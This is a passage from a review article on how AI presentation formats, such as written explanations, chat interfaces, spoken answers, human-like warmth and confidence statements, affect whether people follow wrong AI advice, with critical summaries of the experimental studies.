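- the suggestion with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the AI most
- the suggestion with a written explanation of the kind radiologists put in their reports
- the suggestion with both a map and a written explanation

The same image classifier produced the suggestions in all four formats, though participants believed they were using four different systems. The explanations carried different information, because a map shows where to look while a sentence describes what is there. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, and the researchers divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half.

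Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Text against map | −6.2 |
| AI wrong | Text against text and map | −7.3 |
| AI wrong, explanation more correct | Text against no explanation | −10.1 |
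| AI right, explanation less correct | Text against map | +6.6 |
| AI right, explanation less correct | Text against text and map | +5.7 |

When explanations were written as text, people agreed with the AI more readily, whether or not agreement was warranted. This helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, and did harm when the AI was wrong. The worst case was a wrong suggestion with a fairly accurate explanation. For example, an explanation can correctly describe a cloudy area in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

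Some of the study's effects are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The overall shift is also modest, since people agreed with the AI 67% of the time with text and 64% on average with the other formats. Kayser and colleagues call the over-reliance "significant" in their abstract and "severe" in their summary, but "significant" fits these numbers better.

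Participants nevertheless preferred the written explanations, ranking them first on average and maps last. They also thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. In the 2005 neonatal study, by contrast, most staff preferred the graphs but did better with text. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites a comparison in which 20 people preferred explanations written by a language model to plots of how much each feature had influenced a prediction. These preferences don't show which format would help people catch a mistake.

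### Whether the text is right, and whether readers can tell

These results fit together if text mainly makes people more willing to accept what it conveys. Suppose a written explanation makes people accept an AI's yes-or-no advice 5 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. They are no better at telling good advice from bad, but their accuracy can still rise. If the AI is always right, as in the Delft study, their accuracy rises by 5 points. If it is right 70% of the time, they gain 3.5 points from accepting more right advice and lose 1.5 from accepting more wrong advice, for a net gain of 2. If it is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change.

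The neonatal and weather studies need another explanation, because their texts gave no advice. In the neonatal study, experts had selected the relevant changes in a baby's condition, and in the weather study, fixed rules had turned a forecast into plain words. Readers then made their own decisions. Text like this can save effort without pushing people towards an answer. But neither study tested text with deliberate errors, so they don't show whether a nurse would notice if a summary left out a fall in blood pressure.

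The X-ray study offers some evidence about what makes errors noticeable. Participants could compare each explanation with the image. When they correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the lung may reveal the error, even to a non-specialist. Kayser and colleagues found no such pattern for text. To check a sentence about a faint shadow, the reader has to find the shadow and judge it, which is the skill that non-specialists were short of.

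Having the data in view is not always enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones, however. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people saw a table describing a person and predicted an outcome, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, and accuracy did not change significantly. The table was the same with or without an explanation, but a student's study time and parents' education cannot settle whether that student passed, so readers could check the facts in an explanation but not its conclusion.

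Marusich and colleagues also point out that text can improve understanding, which their own accuracy figures would not measure. In earlier work by Martens and colleagues, people understood a model's reasoning much better from a written account than from raw feature scores, although this did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared explanation charts with and without text written by a language model, but it measured how well people felt they understood the system and how much they trusted it, not their decisions.

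Combining text with a visual format produced the best results in the weather game, and Gkatzia and colleagues recommend it. In the X-ray study, the combination also helped when a right suggestion came with a more correct explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a less correct one. In those cases, accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, and the benefit remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the Delft study, adding charts to text made no significant difference. Those charts repeated the numbers in the text, whereas a saliency map directs readers to the X-ray, where they can look for evidence that the text is wrong.

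## Are errors harder to notice in a chat reply than on a static page?

Two experiments by Anderl and colleagues come closest to testing whether presentation alone makes errors harder to notice. They planted errors in the text and kept the wording identical across formats, whereas changing an explanation from a chart to a paragraph usually changes its content too. People were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard them from a voice assistant than when they read them on an encyclopedia page. The evidence for typed chat replies is weaker, because only the second experiment found a significant difference. Another team found that the interface had no effect on credibility, but their texts contained no planted errors.

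### Errors planted in identical answers

Anderl and colleagues recruited British residents online in June and October 2023. Each participant saw one format: the recording of ChatGPT typing, the video of Alexa speaking, or the encyclopedia page. The first experiment had 556 participants and six topics, including the sinking of the Titanic and the symptoms of appendicitis. The second had 666 participants and four of the same topics. Half of each person's answers were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. The answers that were accurate for one group of participants contained errors for the other.

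Some of the errors were false facts. Others were contradictions, which people could catch without knowing the subject. For example, the answer about meeting a wolf correctly advised making loud noises, but said the purpose was to avoid being noticed.

After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. They did not have to look for errors or point them out. Low discernment in these experiments could therefore mean that people missed the errors, or that they noticed them but still found the answer fairly credible.

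The researchers excluded anyone who reported looking up the facts online, about 7% of the people recruited for each experiment, so the results show how people judge an answer without outside help. The format made no significant difference to how many people reported doing so, which gives no sign that the chat formats discouraged checking.

Format changed how much lower people rated the inaccurate answers than the accurate ones. This effect on discernment was significant in both experiments but small. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The comparisons between pairs of formats were less consistent:

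| Comparison of discernment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken reply against static page | Worse with speech (p < 0.001) | Worse with speech (p = 0.008) |
| Spoken reply against typed chat | Worse with speech (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |
| Typed chat against static page | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Worse with chat (p = 0.029) |

The last row matters most for text chatbots. Anderl and colleagues predicted that discernment would be worse with typed chat than with a static page only after exploring the first experiment's data. They then preregistered this prediction for the second experiment, so the second result is the better test. The two results also conflict less than they seem to. If the difference ran in the same direction both times, as the new prediction implies, combining the two p-values gives about 0.015.

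The change in topics probably does not explain why the gap reached significance only in the second experiment. The researchers dropped the wolf answer because people found it less credible than the others overall. They also dropped a question about how many bones the body has, because people in the two chat formats had rated its false version slightly higher than its true one. Removing that question should have improved discernment in the chat formats.

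In the second experiment, including the brand name (ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia) made no detectable difference to credibility (p = 0.973) or to the effect of format (p = 0.911).

### Social presence, ease and effort

At the end of each experiment, participants rated their reading or listening experience for social presence (the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being), processing fluency (how easy the information felt to take in) and enjoyment from 1 to 7, and for mental effort from 0 to 100.

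| Average rating | Typed chat | Spoken reply | Static page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence, first experiment | 3.72 | 3.41 | 2.49 |
| Social presence, second experiment | 3.53 | 3.26 | 2.56 |
| Processing fluency, first experiment | 5.95 | 5.61 | 5.97 |
| Processing fluency, second experiment | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.90 |
| Enjoyment, first experiment | 4.96 | 4.60 | 5.24 |
| Enjoyment, second experiment | 4.99 | 4.32 | 4.53 |
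| Mental effort, first experiment | 85 | 87 | 86 |
| Mental effort, second experiment | 75 | 78 | 73 |

Both chat formats created more social presence than the static page, and people who felt more social presence found the information more credible. People who found the information easier to take in also found it more credible, but speech was harder to take in than either kind of text. Enjoyment was also associated with higher credibility, but in the first experiment people enjoyed the chat formats less than the page, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

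Anderl and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by an intermediate factor. Social presence raised credibility for the two chat formats, while lower fluency reduced it. Accounting for both factors barely changed the credibility gap between the chat formats and the page, possibly because their effects cancelled out.

This is only weak evidence about why people missed errors, because the analysis predicted credibility rather than how well people told accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The researchers also did not manipulate social presence, fluency or enjoyment separately, so something else may have caused the differences in credibility. They measured each factor once, after all the answers, so the ratings cannot show whether an inaccurate answer felt different from an accurate one.

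Reported mental effort did not differ significantly between formats. Participants did not seem to feel they were paying less attention to the chat, though people may not notice when their attention lapses.

### Watching a chat without taking part

Participants watched or listened to someone else's exchange and could not ask their own questions. Anderl and colleagues argue that a real conversation would probably strengthen the effect of the conversational form, because it would feel more like dealing with another being. They also note that their identical wording removed some language cues, such as those suggesting an agent behind the answer. Earlier studies had linked these cues to people finding wrong information more credible.

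A real conversation also gives people ways to catch mistakes. They can ask about a claim that seems odd, and they may know more about a topic they chose themselves. Participants in these experiments could not ask a second question, so whether the results understate or overstate the problem depends partly on how often people do so in real conversations.

Viewers of the typing video also had to wait for each part of the answer to appear, while readers of the static page could see it all at once. Some of the difference in results may come from this wait rather than from any sense of conversation. Testing a chat reply that appears all at once would help separate the two effects.

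### A study that found no difference

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people short texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text. Each person read four texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, all in the same interface. Two of the texts came from Wikipedia and two from the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. Each text had the same wording in every interface.

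The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three interfaces. Median ratings for competence, which covered how accurate, complete and knowledgeable the text seemed, were 4.25 for ChatGPT, 4.29 for plain text and 4.33 for Wikipedia. Trustworthiness, competence and reading time did not differ significantly between the interfaces.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Anderl and colleagues found an effect and Huschens and colleagues did not:

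- Huschens and colleagues planted no errors, and a manual check of the ChatGPT texts found no major mistakes. Their study could show whether an interface made accurate text more credible, but not whether it made errors harder to notice.
- They used still images, which took away the typing that made Anderl and colleagues' chat look like a live reply.
- After each text, participants answered two comprehension questions. Few people got these wrong, and the questions may have made everyone read carefully, whichever interface they saw.
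- Ratings were already high, which left less room for the chat interface to raise them.

The absence of errors is probably the most important difference, because Anderl and colleagues attribute their results largely to discernment. The use of still images may matter too. Without the typing, the interfaces differed mainly in branding and layout, and Anderl and colleagues found that branding had no effect. The two results are therefore compatible, but a direct test would need to show the same errors in a chat window with typing and in one without it.

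Wording had a clearer effect than the interface. Huschens and colleagues found that people rated the ChatGPT texts as clearer than the Wikipedia texts (medians of 4.50 and 4.33) and read them slightly faster, but did not rate them as more trustworthy or competent.

### Spoken answers

Anderl and colleagues' most consistent result was the difference between speech and a static page, which fits earlier research. They cite *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024), among others, for the finding that people judge spoken information as more credible than written information. The University of Tübingen gives an example from an experiment with smart speakers, in which an answer about appendicitis listed the most common symptoms, then stated that about 80% of those affected do not have the typical symptoms. People noticed such contradictions less often when they heard them.

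A listener cannot look back at an earlier sentence, which may explain part of the difference. But people in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) rated a language model's information as more accurate when it came as both speech and text. If they could still read the answer, the inability to look back cannot be the whole explanation. These ratings do not show whether people missed more errors.

Speech did not increase trust when people used the devices themselves. In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 people asked health questions through a text chat, a smart speaker and a homemade talking robot, all connected to GPT-4. The wording varied because participants could ask follow-up questions. They trusted the information from the text chat significantly more than the robot's (p = 0.024), but trust in the text chat and the speaker did not differ significantly (p = 0.628). In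 interviews, participants said text was easier to process, and one valued being able to go back to it.

With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference between text and speech. It also measured trust rather than the ability to catch errors, and the two don't necessarily change together. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, speech had the lowest averages for fluency and enjoyment, but people found spoken answers at least as credible as typed ones.

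### Direct answers and search results

People often choose between a chatbot and a search engine for information, and the two usually give different content. For *Trusting the Search* (2024), Sun, Ma and colleagues had 21 people look up health questions in a university lab with Google and with a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Trust in the information averaged 4.05 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.77 with Google, a significant difference. The researchers did not measure the answers' accuracy, so the extra trust may have been justified.

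Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, measured accuracy as well. In spring 2023, they gave 90 people five choices, each between two sport utility vehicles. The right choice was the vehicle with more cargo space, measured with the rear seats folded down, for its length. Participants used either a search engine, which returned links, or GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences. The researchers stopped GPT-3.5 from referring back to earlier questions, so the study compares direct answers with search results rather than a conversation with a page.

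For the last choice, the researchers picked a vehicle that the model often got wrong, tending to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of down.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice (minutes) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

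People using the language model took about half as long and did equally well when its answers were reliable. On the last choice, the model gave 27 of the 51 a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle without trying another query. The other 24 got accurate answers and chose correctly. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so people using the language model seemed unaware of the problem.

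Search users were looking at other sources, which did not necessarily contain the model's error, so the gap between 93% and 47% does not show that they were better at noticing mistakes. The experiment does show that people rarely questioned a plausible direct answer, even though they had several queries left. Among people who made only one query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the main question, while those who got a right answer had tended to put it in their own words.

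More recent work suggests that some people recover from a chatbot's mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people looked for information with a chatbot that sometimes gave a wrong initial answer. When it did, those who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer (about 31% lower odds per unit of trust), and those who knew more about chatbots were more likely to (about 51% higher odds per unit of chatbot literacy). Participants who reported more difficulty with the chatbot also did better, perhaps because noticing a problem made the task feel harder. The study did not compare the chatbot with a static page, so it cannot show whether the format made the errors harder to catch.

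### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a change in presentation could make people check the answers. All 120 participants used GPT-3, an older model that gave the same reply to the same query. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model gave them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlights.

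As before, the model often got the last of the three choices wrong. On that choice, 26% of people who saw plain answers were correct, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Both improvements were significant. The colours had no detectable effect on accuracy for the first two choices.

The improvement came mainly from people asking follow-up questions. Among the 19 participants who saw plain answers and first asked for the complete comparison between the two vehicles, only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either of the last two choices. Among those who saw colours and began with the same request, 5 of 24 did so on the second choice, when the first answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 on the third, when it was often wrong. The colours therefore made people more likely to check, especially when checking was useful.

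The experiment favoured this remedy in two ways. First, the researchers chose a question on which the model's errors came with low probabilities, but a model can also be confidently wrong, and its mistake would then be green. Second, they gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last choice, so asking again would usually fix the error. In everyday use, a second query might return the same mistake. Even with these advantages, more than four in ten people who saw the colours chose the wrong vehicle.

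## Do human-like manners make people follow wrong advice?

Chatbots often refer to themselves as "I", praise the question, express feelings or go by a human name. Researchers call these features anthropomorphic cues. Anderl and colleagues linked social presence to higher credibility but did not vary it directly. In experiments that do vary the cues, people often describe the system differently, but the effects on what they do are less consistent. Few of these studies have separated right advice from wrong. In one that did, people agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot was warm, but warmth seems to have raised agreement with right answers about as much.

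### Polite and rude machines

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, studied etiquette in machines with few human features. Their participants diagnosed aircraft engine faults with help from an automated adviser that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The polite version was patient and did not interrupt, while the rude version was impatient and interrupted. According to Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, people trusted the polite version more and performed better with it. In some cases, they worked more efficiently with a polite adviser that was right 60% of the time than with a rude one that was right 80% of the time.

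Better performance does not mean that people followed more wrong advice. It may even suggest that they followed less of it, since anyone who accepted everything from the less reliable adviser would have been wrong 40% of the time. Interruptions are rude, but they also take attention away from the task, so politely worded interruptions might have done as much harm.

*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) later found that rudeness increased both reliance and automation bias. The experiment used the same two reliability levels and another machine without a human persona. With the most capable version of the system, which was right 80% of the time, the extra reliance improved performance. But people also reported a higher workload and less confidence in themselves.

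That loss of confidence may explain the extra reliance. In an experiment by Pak and colleagues, people agreed with an aid 80% of the time when their trust in it was at least as high as their confidence in their own answer, and 34% of the time when it was lower. People could therefore follow a rude machine more often because it makes them doubt themselves, even if they trust it no more.

### A doctor's picture on a diabetes app

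Pak and colleagues tested the effect of a human image on 45 students aged 18 to 26 and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes. Participants answered 30 questions about managing the disease, based on written scenarios. Some worked alone, and the others received suggestions from a simulated smartphone app. The app showed one group a picture of gears and another group a picture of a smiling female doctor. The suggestions were the same in both versions, and 10 of the 30 were wrong.

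Participants could agree with a suggestion, reject it and choose another answer, or look at the alternatives first, which took 30 seconds. The researchers scored each response for dependence on the app, from 1 for immediate rejection to 4 for immediate agreement.

| | Younger adults, gears | Younger adults, doctor | Older adults, gears | Older adults, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
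| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |

The doctor's picture significantly increased dependence in both age groups, but only the younger adults said they trusted the app more, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on older adults.

People who used either version did better than those who worked alone, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. Pak and colleagues did not report dependence separately for right and wrong suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the extra agreements were mistakes. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 67%, about the same as the groups that saw the picture of the doctor. The researchers also attribute faster answers to the picture, but answer times did not differ significantly when they compared the two versions directly.

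Only the picture changed, so this is one of the stricter tests of presentation. However, a picture of a doctor suggests medical expertise as well as a human presence. Including a picture of a person with no medical role would have helped separate the two effects.

Effects in older research were generally small. Pak and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, which combined 25 studies of interfaces with and without a human-like face or figure. The correlation was 0.16 with people's subjective responses and 0.09 with their performance. Squaring these figures shows that the human-like figure accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in responses and 0.8% of the variation in performance. (Pak and colleagues print the second figure as 0.008%, which appears to be a slip.)

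Human-like features might matter more after a system has made mistakes. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues argued that they make trust more resilient. *The Decision to Verify* cites a similar 2024 finding by Cao and colleagues that people were more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it was highly human-like. Forgiveness is reasonable after a rare error but dangerous if the system is often wrong. Pak and colleagues' app made its first error on the eighth question, and participants learned the right answer each time. Comparing their behaviour before and after that error could have shown whether the doctor's picture softened their reaction, but the paper reports only averages.

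### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne tested warmth directly in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with four options each, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

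Some participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same facts in warmer answers that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot as warmer (5.66 against 4.78), but they also found the neutral one fairly warm, so the experiment may understate the difference between a warm chatbot and a truly impersonal one.

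The table shows the estimated effect of the warm style. An odds ratio of 2 means that warmth doubled the odds of the outcome. The odds ratios and their 95% intervals are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Outcome | Chatbot's answer | Coefficient | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the chatbot | Wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.9) | 0.030 |
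| Participant agreed with the chatbot | Right | 0.66 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.8) | 0.057 |
| Participant agreed with the chatbot | Either | 0.47 | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.7) | 0.077 |
| Participant answered correctly | Wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.3) | 0.347 |
| Participant answered correctly | Either | 0.18 | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) | 0.225 |

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. For a typical participant, the estimated chance of agreeing with a wrong answer rose from about 35% to about 53%. But the interval is wide, and the true effect could be very small.

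Yazan and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that people agreed more with the warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. The estimated effect of warmth is nearly as large when the chatbot was right and only just misses significance. One significant result beside one non-significant result does not show that the two effects differ. Showing that would require a test of whether the effect of warmth depends on the chatbot's correctness, which the main models do not include. The difference between the two coefficients is only 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the estimates are treated as independent.

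The evidence for a general effect is also inconclusive (p = 0.077 across all answers). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more willing to agree with the chatbot, whether or not it is right. If so, the harm would depend on how often the chatbot is wrong, as with the written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study.

People agreed with more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers, but the reduction in accuracy was not significant. One possible reason is that each question had three wrong options, so some of the people the warm chatbot persuaded might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

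The models also adjust for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. The researchers measured both after participants had seen the chatbot's answers. If warmth increased trust, and trust increased agreement, the adjustment would hide part of warmth's effect on agreement. A company choosing between the two styles would find an unadjusted comparison of the two groups' agreement rates more useful.

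Warmth had no detectable effect on checking. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited sources other than AI tools for every question and 63 did so for none, which suggests that checking was largely a personal habit. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, four of them unfavourably. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth works subconsciously, which is possible, but people rarely list every influence when they answer an open question.

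### A friendly or a scientific persona

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, expected a scientific manner to be riskier than a friendly one because they thought people would see a scientific chatbot as more authoritative, check it less and agree with it more. Their 57 participants read a conversation about coffee and heart health, written with GPT-4o and then edited. The friendly persona used emojis, humour and informal language, saying for example that filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific persona used statistics and technical terms, and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries.

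Both personas gave the same facts. Participants pressed a button to send each of three prepared questions, and one of the three replies contained an error. Every reply had two links to pages with accurate information. Participants then judged three statements as true or false and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

The chatbot's persona made no significant difference to participants' agreement with it, accuracy or trust. This is weak evidence that personas don't matter, because each participant saw only one error. With fewer than 30 people per persona, the study would probably also have missed any difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

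Degachi and colleagues did find an effect on checking. People loaded the source pages more often with the friendly persona (p = 0.007), although they did not open significantly more of the links. The researchers present persona design as a promising way to encourage checking, but the result is fragile for several reasons:

- Two-thirds of participants opened no links at all, while four loaded source pages more than 20 times.
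- The statistical model assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average. Here the average was 3.6 and the variance about 58, and when counts vary this much, the model can make chance differences look significant.
- The model estimates 17 effects from 57 people. Its coefficient for persona is −71 on a logarithmic scale, which is too extreme to describe real behaviour.

The effect also varied in direction. Participants with low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) checked sources more with the scientific persona. Degachi and colleagues suggest that these participants may have found its language harder to follow and gone to the sources for help.

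Participants also disagreed about the friendly persona. Some found it pleasant and human-like, while others thought it was too informal for a health topic.

### More human-like, but not always more trusted

Two much larger projects challenge the assumption that people trust a system more when it seems more human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's design cues, including a human name, a human emoji, informal language and varying response times, and its sociability cues, including empathy, warmth and questions meant to build a relationship.

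When the chatbot had both sets of cues, people rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and sent it more messages (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations). But they did not rate it as more intelligent or competent.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points that were worth money. Participants could send any number of points to the chatbot, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. They sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or more.

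The study is therefore good evidence against a general increase in this kind of trust. It is weaker evidence about wrong advice, because the game measures whether people expect a chatbot to return their points, not whether they believe its factual claims. The conversations also involved no important decision, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that the results may not apply to medical or financial advice.

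The average may hide differences between countries. Human-like design increased self-reported trust among Brazilian participants, while some human-like features reduced it among Japanese participants. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

Some human-like behaviour reduced trust in another project. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In two studies, 628 people in the United States and then 3,646 people in four countries read and rated a selection. Conversations in which the chatbot behaved like a companion received lower ratings for cognitive trust, which covers willingness to rely on a chatbot for information. The effect was small in both studies (coefficients of −0.13 and −0.04).

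Trust consistently fell when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user, for example by starting an otherwise ordinary answer with "Well, my darling". It also fell when a chatbot said it had a sister. But reminders that the chatbot was an AI also reduced cognitive trust in the first study, so a preference for machine-like behaviour doesn't fully explain these results. People may have disliked anything that seemed out of place in the conversation.

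The raters were reading someone else's conversation with a chatbot. A term of endearment may seem absurd to an observer but not to someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months. Anthis and colleagues did not measure whether anyone acted on the chatbot's information.

Besides Cohn and colleagues' result for speech in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, other evidence on ratings points towards more trust:

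- Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found that warmth and cognitive empathy predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions. Competence predicted trust as well.
- Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which first-person pronouns, human names and emotional language increased trust. They add that the same features can seem strange when they do not match what a system can do.
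- *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues, in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser based on a language model more, although its guidance was objectively worse.

The last finding is the most worrying of these, because trust rose while quality fell, though it concerns ratings rather than decisions.

These findings conflict less than they seem, because "human-like" covers very different behaviour. A chatbot may seem appropriate when it shows empathy to a worried user but not when it calls a stranger "darling". Another explanation, from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, is that human-like manners raise trust only when people also think the system is competent and shares their goals. The human-like cues in their study did not change perceived competence, which fits this explanation, but the study did not vary competence to test it.

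### Describing the system as a machine

People's ideas about a chatbot also come from what they hear about it beforehand. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Another group saw no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the models learn from data.

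In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The second, with 604 people, found the same and also measured how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

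This behavioural result suggests that seeing the system as less human can help people notice warning signs. But consistency is not a reliable guide to whether an answer is correct. The video also explained how language models generate text, so the benefit may come from that knowledge rather than from seeing the system as less human. Changing "I" to "the system" in a chatbot's replies might not have the same effect.

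### Which cues have changed decisions?

Warm wording is the only cue tested here that has been shown to increase agreement with answers the researchers knew to be wrong. The finding comes from one experiment with three wrong answers per person. The doctor's picture also changed behaviour, but there are no separate figures for right and wrong suggestions, so the change could have been harmful, helpful or both.

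| Cue | Effect on decisions | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, non-interrupting manner | Better performance in 2004; bad manners increased reliance in 2024 | More trust in 2004 |
| Doctor's picture | More dependence, not separated into right and wrong advice | More trust among younger adults only |
| Warm wording | More agreement with wrong answers, and a similar but non-significant rise for right ones | Chatbot seemed warmer |
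| Friendly rather than scientific persona | No significant difference in agreement or accuracy | No significant difference in trust |
| Human name, informal style and empathy | No difference in points entrusted; no wrong advice tested | More human-like, but no general rise in trust |
| Claims of a relationship | Not measured | Less trust |

A better test of warmth would give each person many more wrong answers and directly compare how warmth affects whether people follow right and wrong advice. It would also include a chatbot that people do not find warm, which the existing experiment lacked because even its neutral version seemed friendly.

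## Is confidence understood better in words or in numbers?

An AI system can introduce an answer with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", put "85% confidence" underneath it, or say nothing about its confidence. In the largest experiment to compare words with percentages on the same chatbot answers, both had small effects on people's ratings. In an experiment that recorded decisions, people who saw hedges answered more questions correctly, but people with no AI scored slightly higher still. Several tests published in 2026 found that the confidence numbers language models state are a poor guide to whether their answers are right, even though percentages look more precise than hedges.

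### What a confidence statement can do

A hedge lowers the confidence an answer conveys, and a strengthener such as "certainly" raises it. Neither changes the answer, so a confidence statement can only help by changing which answers people accept or check. If hedges make people doubt every answer equally, over-reliance falls but under-reliance rises. Hedges reliably improve decisions only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

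A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain should be right. Suppose three systems give the same 100 answers but state their confidence differently. Each gets 54 of 60 easy questions and 24 of 40 hard ones right, for a total of 78.

| | Stated confidence, easy questions | Stated confidence, hard questions | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Errors found by checking every answer marked below 80% |
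|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 60% | 0 points | 16 of 22, with 40 checks |
| System B | 78% | 78% | 0 points | 22 of 22, with 100 checks |
| System C | 98% | 90% | 17 points | None |

Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A helps a user decide what to check. System C is badly overconfident, but it gives hard questions lower scores. A user who had learned to treat its "90%" as a warning could find as many errors as with System A. A useful number therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones and mean what the reader thinks it means.

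### How people read "likely" and "85%"

People differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely", according to research reviewed in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020). This variation is a common argument for using numbers instead, though several studies found that people misread numbers too.

Van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in published statistics. In the first of four online experiments, participants read a short text about a statistic, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the combined results of all four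 experiments as differences, in standard deviations, from giving the estimate alone.

| Effect on | Verbal statement | Numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.88 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.03 |

The verbal statement made people doubt the figure much more than the range did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports a similar result and advises against replacing a known range with a general remark that the figure is uncertain.

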